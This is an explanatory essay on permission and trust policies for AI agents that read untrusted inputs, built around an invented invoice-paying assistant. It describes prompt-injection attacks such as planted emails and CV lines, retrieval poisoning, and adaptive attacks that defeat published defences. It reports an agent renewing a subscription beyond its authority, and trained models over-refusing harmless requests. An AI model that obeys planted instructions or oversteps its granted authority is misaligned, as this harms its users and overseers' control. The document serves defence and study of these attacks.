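# Permission and trust policies for AI agents that read untrusted inputs

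## What the policy has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools, reads their results and chooses the next step. Definitions vary slightly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The tools may search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or move money. Strangers write much of what these tools return, and the agent then acts with its user's permissions.

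A permission and trust policy is a set of rules that takes the task, the inputs the agent has read and the tool call it proposes, and returns one of three answers: allow, ask or refuse. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a function, such as reading mail or paying an invoice. Permission here means what the software around the agent will let it do, regardless of what the agent requests. A payment system that rejects large payments enforces a permission, while a line in the agent's instructions that forbids them is only advice.

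An invented example makes this easier to follow: a purchasing assistant at a mid-sized company, which reads supplier emails and can pay invoices.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and places the same cycle at the core of every agent. In the purchasing assistant, the cycle starts when a user types "Pay the October invoice from Halden Paper". The software around the model, called the harness, puts that sentence into a prompt with the operator's standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and produces new tokens. These form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a search of the mailbox for Halden's invoice.

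The harness, not the model, carries out each tool call. It runs the search, appends the request and the emails it found to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next output may be a request to look up Halden in the supplier register, and the one after that a request to pay. The cycle ends when the model produces a plain message instead of a tool call.

Every tool call passes through the harness, which is ordinary software, before it has any effect, so a policy can act there. But the prompt grows with each step, and Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. An email the agent opened in its second step is therefore still part of the input when the model proposes a payment in its twentieth, and one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Agents that keep a memory between tasks can also carry text from one task to the next, and the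 Frontier Model Forum warns that a flawed premise can stay in memory long after its source has gone.

### No wall between data and instructions

Codex gives each message in its opening prompt a role. In order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Tool results enter as a separate type of item. These labels indicate how much weight a passage should have, but they don't stop it from influencing the output, because the model processes everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

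In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent input reserved for data. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and that line reaches the model by the same route as the recruiter's own instruction.

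Prompt injection means planting instructions in untrusted input so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Untrusted input is any text reaching the agent that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gives a simple example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker sends the user's assistant a polite email claiming that the user wants his password reset messages forwarded to a stranger and then deleted from his inbox. The attacker needs an email address but no technical skill. Security writers call this indirect prompt injection. Direct prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from the user, is a different problem.

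How often such attacks succeed is harder to say. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from 2025 that worked against ChatGPT in half of the test runs. That figure applies to one email and one user prompt, and OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. But an attacker can keep trying. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) summarises a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their attacks as they went. Their attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal, exceeded 90 percent against most of the defences. The majority of those defences had originally reported rates near zero. Policy writers should therefore assume that some planted instructions will get through.

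### Orders and errors

An input can do harm in two ways, which need different defences. It can contain instructions that the agent follows, as in every case so far. It can also be false, stale or incomplete, and so mislead an agent that follows only its user's instructions.

The second way doesn't need an attacker. If Halden Paper changed banks in the spring and nobody updated the register, the agent does what its user asked and sends the money to the wrong account. If an email quotes the full price and omits a credit note from August, the agent pays the right account too much. Course slides from UT Austin attribute every untrusted source to an "attacker—or accident" and list a stale file alongside a hostile email and a web page.

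False statements can come from attackers as well as from honest people making mistakes, and much real fraud relies on them. Suppose someone writes from an address one letter away from Halden's to announce that the company has a new bank account. The email contains no instruction to any assistant, only a lie of the kind that accounts clerks have faced for years. OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks on its agents increasingly resemble this sort of social engineering, and that screening inputs for malicious text then amounts to detecting lies, often without the necessary context. It is therefore more useful to ask what a passage would do to the agent if it succeeded than why its author wrote it.

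Each defence misses attacks that the other would stop. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still pay the impostor, because it would find only an account number, with no instruction to ignore. Checking account numbers against the register would stop that payment but not an order to forward the mailbox. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) acknowledge this limit in their own system, which blocks tool calls that the user's request did not authorise. Their scope excludes injections that only distort a summary, because these produce no tool call to block. It also excludes ambiguous requests such as "pay the bill" when several invoices are open.

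### Facts can come from documents, permission cannot

A document may supply facts, but it cannot grant permission, and the rest of the policy depends on this distinction. Permission comes from the user's request and the operator's rules, and nothing the agent reads afterwards can widen it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, makes it a test condition that untrusted content may influence what an agent does but must not be able to authorise a sensitive action. The attack email from 2025 included a sentence, below its business-like bullet points, claiming that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles. Anyone can type such a sentence, so the policy needs to state that it does not grant permission.

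The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because facts can determine the details of permitted actions. The user has authorised the payment of Halden's October invoice, but the amount and the account number come from an email. If the agent relies on the email alone for both, the sender in effect decides where the money goes, without having granted any permission. The policy therefore has to cover the whole call (pay this amount to this account) and require support for it from something the sender can't change, such as an entry in the register. Rules that track each piece of data from its source can automate this check. Users also blur the distinction when they write "do whatever Anna's email asks". This gives Anna's email some authority, and the operator has to decide in advance how much a user may give it, because paying on Anna's word carries more risk than drafting replies on it.

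An agent can also exceed its authority when none of the documents it reads is hostile or faulty. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor is approved and the price is within the payment limit, but the renewal is outside the agent's authority because its task was to process invoices and a renewal commits the company to a contract. An employee would recognise the new commitment and escalate it, and conventional software would stop because no rule covered the case. The agent may instead infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and pay for it.

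### Least privilege and the dangerous combinations

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job requires, which AI Engineer traces to the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. It matters for agents because, as David C points out, a successful injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. An assistant that pays invoices should therefore have no tool for editing the supplier register, even if one would be useful. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds in software.

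Least privilege deals with tools one at a time, but Willison pointed out the danger of combining tools that look harmless separately. His "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions in that content, collect the private data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel, which suggests that this is the easiest place to block the attack. He also warns that even loading an image from a web address, or showing a link for the user to click, is enough to send data out.

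The trifecta describes theft of data and nothing else. An agent that deletes files or pays a fraudster on a stranger's orders has leaked no secret. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, widens the idea to take in such cases. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

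- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A task that needs all three properties and cannot restart with an empty context should not run without supervision, by which Meta means human approval or some other reliable check. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. For example, it can browse the web first, then permanently lose its outgoing connection before it opens internal systems. The untrusted text is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send data out.

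Willison welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available, but he added an objection to *New prompt injection papers*. Untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when there is no private data to steal, although Meta's diagram marked that pair as safe. The objection is sound, and it is compatible with Meta's own text, which says the rule targets only the gravest consequences of injection and supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. The rule also offers little protection against ordinary mistakes, such as a session with two of the properties paying an invoice twice.

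### What it costs to give one up

People want agents to have each of the three properties, and each hypothetical design that Meta works through restricts something useful. For example, a travel assistant that reads the web and knows its user's details must ask before every booking or deposit. A research assistant that browses the web freely must work without the user's logged-in accounts.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode is an example of a released product giving up outside communication. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting switches off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and limits browsing to cached pages, so search results may be missing or stale. Using cached pages lowers the risk of theft but raises the risk of acting on old information. Injected text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and spoil an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing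 Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls the setting unnecessary for most users, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that it removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful.

Stricter schemes can reduce what an agent is able to do. David C relays a proposal that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. According to The Record, the proposal's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Sequeira and Iqbal cite a benchmark of open-ended tasks on which CaMeL, a design that derives the permitted steps from the user's request and enforces them, completed none. They are promoting a rival system, and open-ended tasks are the worst case for a design that plans ahead. Paying a known supplier's invoice is far more predictable, so the loss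 of capability there should be smaller.

### The purchasing assistant

Sequeira and Iqbal sort an agent's tools into trusted retrieval, untrusted retrieval and actions, and much the same division serves for the purchasing assistant.

| Input or action | What it contains or does | For inputs: who could have written it. For actions: how reversible and how costly |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the user's request | The task, such as paying Halden's October invoice | The user, an employee with authority to buy; text the user pasted in may come from anyone |
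| Input: internal supplier register | Names, bank accounts, payment terms | Finance staff; entries may be stale, or copied from an email that nobody checked |
| Input: supplier emails | Invoices, queries, notices of new bank details | Anyone who knows the address, including impostors and thieves inside a real supplier's mailbox |
| Input: web pages | Prices, product details, company addresses | The site's owner and anyone who can post there |
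| Action: file a draft | Saves an unsent email or an unreleased payment | Easy to delete; costs a little attention |
| Action: send an email | Delivers text to a supplier or to anyone else | No recall once it is delivered; costs range from embarrassment to a leaked contract |
| Action: pay an invoice | Moves money out of the company's account | Hard to recover; costs up to the full amount |

Sources classed as trusted need continued review. Sequeira and Iqbal count a user's drafts as trusted because the email program manages them itself. But once an agent that has read a stranger's email starts saving drafts, those drafts can contain the stranger's words, and the folder should no longer be trusted.

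The assistant has all three of the properties Meta counts, so the policy has to restrict at least one. It could let the assistant read mail only from registered suppliers, but the assistant would then miss the first quote from a new supplier and would still read mail from a thief using Halden's mailbox. It could remove access to the register and the bank account. The assistant could then no longer pay anybody or check an account number, but it could still send emails that a stranger had influenced. Or the policy could keep the assistant's access and let it only file drafts, leaving an employee to send each message and release each payment. The drafts-only version is probably the most workable for a company starting out. It spares the employee the typing but not much of the checking, and it protects the money only as long as the employee actually reads what the assistant has prepared.

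A policy can be finer than that, because the Rule of Two counts the properties of a whole session while the damage comes from single calls. A payment of 40 euros to an account that Halden has used for six years does not need the same treatment as a first payment of 40,000 to an account that appeared in this morning's mail. To treat them differently, whoever sets the policy has to answer five questions, in this order:

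1. What should the agent believe? The register and the email give different account numbers for Halden, and at most one of them is current.
2. Whom should it obey? The user and the operator give orders, and the model has to treat everything else it reads as material.
3. What should the software permit? Some calls can go ahead on the strength of an email, some need support from a better source, and some should never go ahead.
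4. When should it ask? A reviewer, either a person or a separate model, can settle doubtful calls, but only so many in a day.
5. How can anyone tell that the answers work? The company has to attack its own assistant and feed it honest mistakes, before release and afterwards.

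## Deciding which retrieved documents to believe

Suppose an assistant finds that a supplier register and an email received this morning give different account numbers for Halden Paper. The assistant has to treat both documents as evidence and estimate how likely each one is to be correct. Whether a document also contains instructions is a separate problem.

Most research on which documents to believe comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software searches a collection for passages that match a question and places the best matches in the prompt, so the model can answer from them as well as from its training. An agent that searches a mailbox or the web does much the same thing, often many times in one task.

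### What a search ranking measures

The retriever, the software that finds passages, commonly turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the passages closest to the question. Closeness measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is true, so a forged Halden invoice can score well. Retrievers also measure relevance imperfectly. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that they score a bare sentence of evidence above a longer document containing the same sentence, so a short passage can displace a more useful one.

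Web search engines rank pages by more than how well they match the meaning of a query. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that two decades of work against people who game the rankings have made a high position hard to fake, so rank carries some information about reliability. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) doesn't rely on rank, because attackers can manipulate it. The disagreement is partly about which search tool one has in mind. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sampled 8,933 top-ranked web results for ordinary queries and classed 4.3 percent as content farms or similar low-credibility sites. At that rate, an agent that reads thirty such results has roughly a three in four chance of meeting at least one bad page, if the bad pages are spread evenly. A mailbox search usually has no comparable defences.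 It returns whatever best matches "Halden October invoice", and an impostor can put those words in the subject line.

### Planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker can pick a question and a false answer, then plant a few texts that the retriever will select for that question and that lead the model to that answer. Five planted texts per question, in a database of millions of texts, produced the attacker's answer 90 percent of the time, and the defences tested were insufficient. A large database offers little protection because the model sees only the few passages the retriever selects. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports better results than earlier attacks with only one planted text per question.

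### What sways a model

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models a disputed yes-or-no question with one paragraph for each side, in both orders, and recorded which paragraph the answer followed. When the researchers asked the models which paragraphs were convincing, the replies correlated only weakly with the paragraphs that had swayed their answers. So an operator can't reliably find out what an agent relies on by asking it.

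A document's stated source can also affect whether a model believes it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one fact, and each was attributed to an invented source. The researchers measured how much these attributions changed the probability of each answer. The models favoured government bodies most, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured popular sources over obscure ones. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that models also favour passages more relevant to the question, claims that occur often, and text written by other language models.

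Models rank sources fairly sensibly, but repetition can override that ranking. Schuster and colleagues gave models one government table and two identical social media tables that contradicted it. When each copy named a different account, every model switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When both copies named the same account, the shift was still 30 points, but when a single copy named both accounts, it was only 6. The models responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it. Telling them to ignore repetition weakened the effect but did not reliably remove it. Extra training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79 percent. These models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so a stronger model that reasons first might do better. But agents may have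 the same tendency. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence that they met early or repeatedly.

### Search agents and unreliable pages

Unlike these models, a search agent can look for more evidence when something seems wrong. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents do so. They generated four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and asked 587 questions that a model could not answer from memory. In half of the runs, they put one plausible false article at the top of the first search results. They left everything else in place, including the truthful articles that contradicted it, and let the agents search and read for up to 100 rounds.

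With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. Among OpenAI's earlier models, o3 fell from 48.4 to 16.7 percent and GPT-4o from 27.2 to 3.8 percent. The agents barely searched more, with GPT-5 making 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, and they kept stating high confidence. People who used the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it, which shows the questions were answerable, although the human sample was small and came from one world. Shah and Ozgur used a plain prompt and models from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents with better instructions may not fail this badly.

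Results on the real web vary much more. Dong and colleagues added one unreliable page to genuine search results in 300 test cases and ran 17 models in three agent designs. They counted an attack as successful if the final answer showed the harm the page was meant to cause. The success rate ranged from 90.5 percent for GPT-4.1-mini when it was given the search results to 4.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could call the search tool itself. Misinformation was the most damaging category, ahead of planted instructions. No planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5 with tool calling, but some false claims did.

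GPT-5 did comparatively well in this test and badly in Shah and Ozgur's. The different set-ups probably explain much of the gap. Dong and colleagues put the bad page last in the list, did not ask for it to be persuasive, and used real subjects that a model has some background knowledge of. Shah and Ozgur put theirs first, wrote it to look credible, and invented the subject. A supplier's bank account is more like an invented subject, because no model learns Halden's account number in training and the email is its only evidence.

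Extra searches help when software requires the agent to make them. Attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded about 74 percent of the time when the model could stop searching early, whether its limit was three, six or nine searches. When Dong and colleagues forced it to use every search, the rate fell to 50 percent with three searches and 37 percent with nine. The extra searches have to reach sources the attacker doesn't control, however, because repeated searches of the same mailbox may return only more emails from the attacker.

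### Rating and filtering sources

The simplest defence is a list of sources prepared in advance. To judge the pages that chat assistants cite, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used ratings of about 8,000 web domains from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades publishers, and excluded unrated domains. A researcher can exclude them, but an agent encounters them all the time and needs a rule for handling them. *SourceBench* (2026) avoids this gap by scoring the page itself, using a model guided by human-labelled examples. Its criteria include whether the claims are verifiable and cite primary sources, and whether the domain is known for scams. The policy's thresholds must then determine which permission each score selects. Any rating of a sender or site also carries over to whoever takes over the account, so a thief who gets into Halden's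 mailbox would be trusted as much as Halden.

Filtering takes place after the search and before the agent reads. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini inspect each result and remove the unreliable ones. It caught 44.2 percent of them and roughly halved the attack success rate. A warning in the agent's prompt did very little, even though GPT-4.1-mini can recognise unreliable sources when that is its only task. A separate check is therefore more useful than a warning. But most of the pages it caught were written with little effort to look reliable, and it would catch fewer careful forgeries.

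Another kind of filter looks for outliers, documents that disagree with the rest. It needs the answer that each document supports on its own, which a single prompt containing all of them can't provide.

### Answering from each document, then voting

When ten passages share a prompt, one false passage can affect how the model uses the other nine. Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG prevents this by running the model separately on each passage, or on small groups of passages. Each run produces an answer or "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, the software counts how many runs chose each option. For free text, it extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. A false passage can therefore influence only one answer and add at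 most one to any count.

Suppose seven of ten retrieved documents support answer A and three support answer B. If an attacker replaces one of the A documents with a false one that supports B, A's lead shrinks by two. One replacement leaves A ahead six to four, and a second produces a tie. An attacker who can only add documents may need more of them, because each addition to a list of ten pushes out the lowest-ranked document, which may already have supported B.

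This arithmetic holds whatever the false documents contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. Xiang and colleagues call this guarantee certifiable robustness. It depends on a limit to how many documents the attacker controls, and no method can recover the truth from the documents alone once the false ones match or outnumber the useful honest ones. A stable vote can also be wrong, for example when seven honest documents all repeat the same outdated number.

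In tests on 100 questions about recent events, using the small model Mistral-7B and ten passages per question, ordinary RAG answered 69 percent correctly. One poisoned passage cut that to 16 percent. RobustRAG's keyword version scored 71 percent without the poisoned passage and 72 percent with it. The 72 percent applies only to that particular attack; RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer correctly, whatever one malicious passage contained, on only 38 percent of questions. With multiple-choice questions, the guaranteed share rose to 71 percent because votes are easier to count than keywords.

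The method made answers take between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long and lowered the quality of longer texts. Even with no attack, the keyword version reduced the score for short biographies written by Mistral-7B from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. An invoice assistant would lose less quality, because account numbers and amounts are short.

### Weighting by reliability

A simple majority vote among retrieved documents gives a government registry and an anonymous post the same weight. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) proposes getting one answer from each source and weighting its vote by the source's estimated reliability. Estimating reliability by hand requires a great deal of fact-checking.

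Shen and colleagues take the weights from the search ranking, or from a reliability score if one exists. As in RobustRAG, the model first answers from each document alone. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model answers from those. If two sets are the same size, the software keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. In their illustration, documents 1, 2 and 3 agree with each other and so do 1, 2 and 5, so the method keeps 1, 2 and 3.

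The table gives Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures, in percent, for questions about recent events with ten retrieved documents. The corrupted document contained planted instructions. The researchers report similar trends when it contained false factual claims instead.

| Model | Method | All documents clean | Top document corrupted | Tenth document corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 |
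| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Largest consistent set | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary RAG | 64 | 49 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 56 | 53 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | Largest consistent set | 70 | 68 | 60 |

Both defences work, and keeping whole documents loses less information than reducing them to keywords. The exact margin between the two defences is less certain. Shen and colleagues measured 56 percent for RobustRAG on clean documents with Mistral-7B, while the original RobustRAG paper reported 71 percent on the same question set under somewhat different conditions.

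ReliabilityRAG also includes a theorem that if the attacker controls no more than a fifth of the documents and the contradiction detector rarely errs, the chance that a malicious document gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With a perfect detector, the method works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half. With eight honest documents, the theorem requires the detector to report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6 percent of the time. The detector that Shen and colleagues chose is right 91 percent of the time on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately hard one. Those figures measure something slightly different, but they suggest that for ten documents the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

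Comparing every possible set takes too long with hundreds of documents, so for larger collections the method draws small random samples and favours reliable documents. In the tests it drew twenty samples of two documents each from a list of fifty, with each document 10 percent less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it. At each draw, the top document has about a 10 percent chance of being chosen and the fiftieth about 0.06 percent. This protects well against corrupted documents at the bottom of the list. With Mistral-7B, accuracy stayed at 72 percent when the fiftieth document was corrupted, but fell to 54 percent when the first was. The weighting helps only to the extent that attackers can't corrupt the highly ranked documents. The more recent *PRA-RAG* (2026) also samples small subsets, but combines numerical representations of the texts instead of comparing written answers.

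### Copies are not confirmation

Votes and consistent sets both count documents, and agreement between documents is worth much less if they share an origin. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely at the start, so that the odds are 1 to 1. A source that is right 80 percent of the time is four times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no, since 80 divided by 20 is 4. Its yes moves the odds to 4 to 1. If three such sources make their errors independently and all say yes, the factors multiply:

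4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The odds are then 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5 percent. If the second and third documents are copies of the first, they would repeat its answer whether or not the claim was true. Each contributes a factor of 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80 percent.

Models don't make this distinction well by themselves, as the experiment with repeated tables showed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models against the rules of probability and found that their confidence did not reflect how unreliable a piece of evidence was. The usual checks don't catch the problem either. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that a citation can support a claim without being independent of the other citations, and that well-known tests of search agents score the answer and ignore duplicated evidence.

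The policy has to define what counts as one source. Three news sites that reprint a press release are one source for its claims, and two email addresses at the same company may be one source if one attacker could send email from both. When nobody can tell whether two documents share an origin, it is safer to count them as one source.

### The changed bank account

Suppose an assistant reads an email from Halden Paper announcing a new bank account, and a second email, apparently from Halden's finance director, confirms the number the next day. A vote among the documents would favour the new account two to none, and the sender could widen the margin by sending more emails. Every voting method assumes a limit on how many documents an attacker can supply, but an attacker can send any number of emails to a public address. Because the two emails may share an author, the policy should treat them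 as one source.

The supplier register has a different author from the emails. Suppose its account numbers are right 99 percent of the time, and an email is right 80 percent of the time. If either the old number or the new one is correct, the register gives odds of 99 to 1 for the old number. Two emails by one author count as one source, so together they give odds of 4 to 1 for the new number. Combining the two leaves odds of about 25 to 1 for the old number. Even three independent sources as reliable as an email would give odds of only 64 to 1 for the new number, not quite enough to outweigh the register. The 80 percent figure is also generous, because thieves often write emails requesting payment to a new account.

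The assistant must check a changed bank account in an email against the supplier register before sending any money to it. If the two disagree, the assistant should hold the payment and report the conflict rather than pay the old account, because the register entry may be out of date. A finance employee can then call Halden on the number already on file, not the one in the email, and correct the register if the change is real. If the employee instead copied the new account number from the email, the register would no longer be an independent check on it.

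## Getting the model to treat tool output as data

Besides a doubtful account number, an email may contain an instruction to the assistant, such as to forward a contract. The model should treat that instruction as part of the email's contents and carry on with its user's task. Developers can make this more likely by training the model to rank instructions by source, or by running a detector over tool results before the model reads them.

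### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, argues that models follow planted instructions because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the application developer's. It proposes ranking the system message first, the user second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between the system and the user.

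The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned, and give the example of a user who asks a car salesman bot to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction either contradicts the higher-ranked ones or has nothing to do with them. The model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't proceed otherwise.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn the ranking into a formal rule. Start with every possible response. Go through the roles from highest to lowest, and at each one keep only the responses that also satisfy that role's instructions. If no response would be left, skip that role. With C_i for the responses that satisfy role i, and B_i for the responses still allowed after role i:

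B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if this set is not empty; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

Suppose the operator forbids payments to accounts outside the register, the user asks the model to pay Halden's October invoice, and an email contains a demand for payment to a new account. No response satisfies all three, so the model ignores the email's demand. If the email instead contains a request for a copy of Halden's contract, and neither the operator nor the user has mentioned contracts, the model could both pay the invoice and send the contract, so the formula, read literally, permits the request. Wallace and colleagues' definition avoids this by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. An operator can get the same result with a standing instruction that requests in emails carry no authority, because every such request then conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction.

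The ranks are also too coarse to separate the supplier register from a stranger's email, since both reach the model as tool results and share the lowest rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels, arguing that production systems already need more than three. Images are another gap, since many suppliers send their invoices as scans and, according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), earlier work on the hierarchy dealt only with text.

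### How the training works

Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training example. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

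The researchers were stricter about tool results, and assumed that every instruction in them was misaligned. They took existing examples of a model browsing the web and had a second model insert instructions into the search results. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train the second model to confuse the first. Then they trained the first model to produce its original answer despite the insertions.

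GPT-3.5 Turbo became more robust on all the main tests after this training, by up to 63 percent. It also resisted instructions in the results of tools other than the browser, even though the training data had left those tools out. The training worked much better than a system message that only described the hierarchy. But the model refused harmless requests more often in two tests where those requests were designed to look like attacks.

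If another model grades the answers, this kind of training also rewards the ones it wrongly approves. Guo and colleagues avoid this by using tasks that a short program can grade. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a gap for a lower-ranked message that conflicts with it. The program checks only whether the response obeys the high-ranked instruction, so the same check works for any message placed in the gap.

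During training, an attacker model writes the message for the gap. It tests the message on the current version of the model being trained and uses the program's result to revise it, up to a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The messages get harder as training goes on because the attacker always tests them on the latest version.

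A model could earn much of this reward by refusing anything suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the higher-ranked instruction describes as not confidential, and counted refusals of them as failures. Training without these tasks raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but lowered the score for handling harmless requests from 95.0 to 83.1 percent. Comparisons of model robustness should therefore include both figures.

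With the full set of tasks, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its score rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, some of which tried to make an agent send malicious emails, but only from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public test. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary conversation, winning 66 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists that drop under the heading "No capability regressions", which understates it.

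### Screening what the tools return

A detector works outside the model, so an operator can add one without retraining. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one used in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in auto mode runs most commands without asking the user. The detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans files, web pages, command output and responses from external tools before they enter the agent's prompt. When a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves the passage in place and adds a warning telling the agent to treat it as suspect and go by what the user asked for.

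Other companies offer similar products, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which Microsoft combines with a method for marking off untrusted text in the prompt (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*). The simplest detectors look for suspicious words, but Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, consider such filters fragile on their own because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. A language model used as a detector can go by meaning, but it still has to guess the purpose of a passage like "Please send the signed copy to our new office," which may be a normal request or part of an attempted theft.

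Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, because hostile emails are rare. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads 2,000 emails a month and two of them contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 90 percent of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise about 22 alarms, 20 of them false. These rates are invented. Anthropic publishes error rates for a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions, but not for the probe.

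### Warning, removing or stopping

With so many false alarms, a warning is a sensible default. If the detector wrongly flags Halden's invoice, the assistant can still read the amount and the due date, so the mistake does little harm. Anthropic takes the same approach when one agent hands a task to another. If a check on the second agent's work finds signs of a takeover, the first agent still receives the results, with a warning at the top.

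A warning only works if the model follows it, and the suspect text stays in the prompt for every later step. Reminders can also make a model perform worse. Guo and colleagues tested several additions around the model, including one that repeated the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked text and one that spelled out the hierarchy in the system prompt. Most of the additions made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust. For the version already trained on the hierarchy, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in capability, and some additions made both worse. Those reminders appeared in every prompt, while Anthropic's appears only after an alarm, so the result may not apply to it. Still, an operator should test a warning with the model that will receive it.

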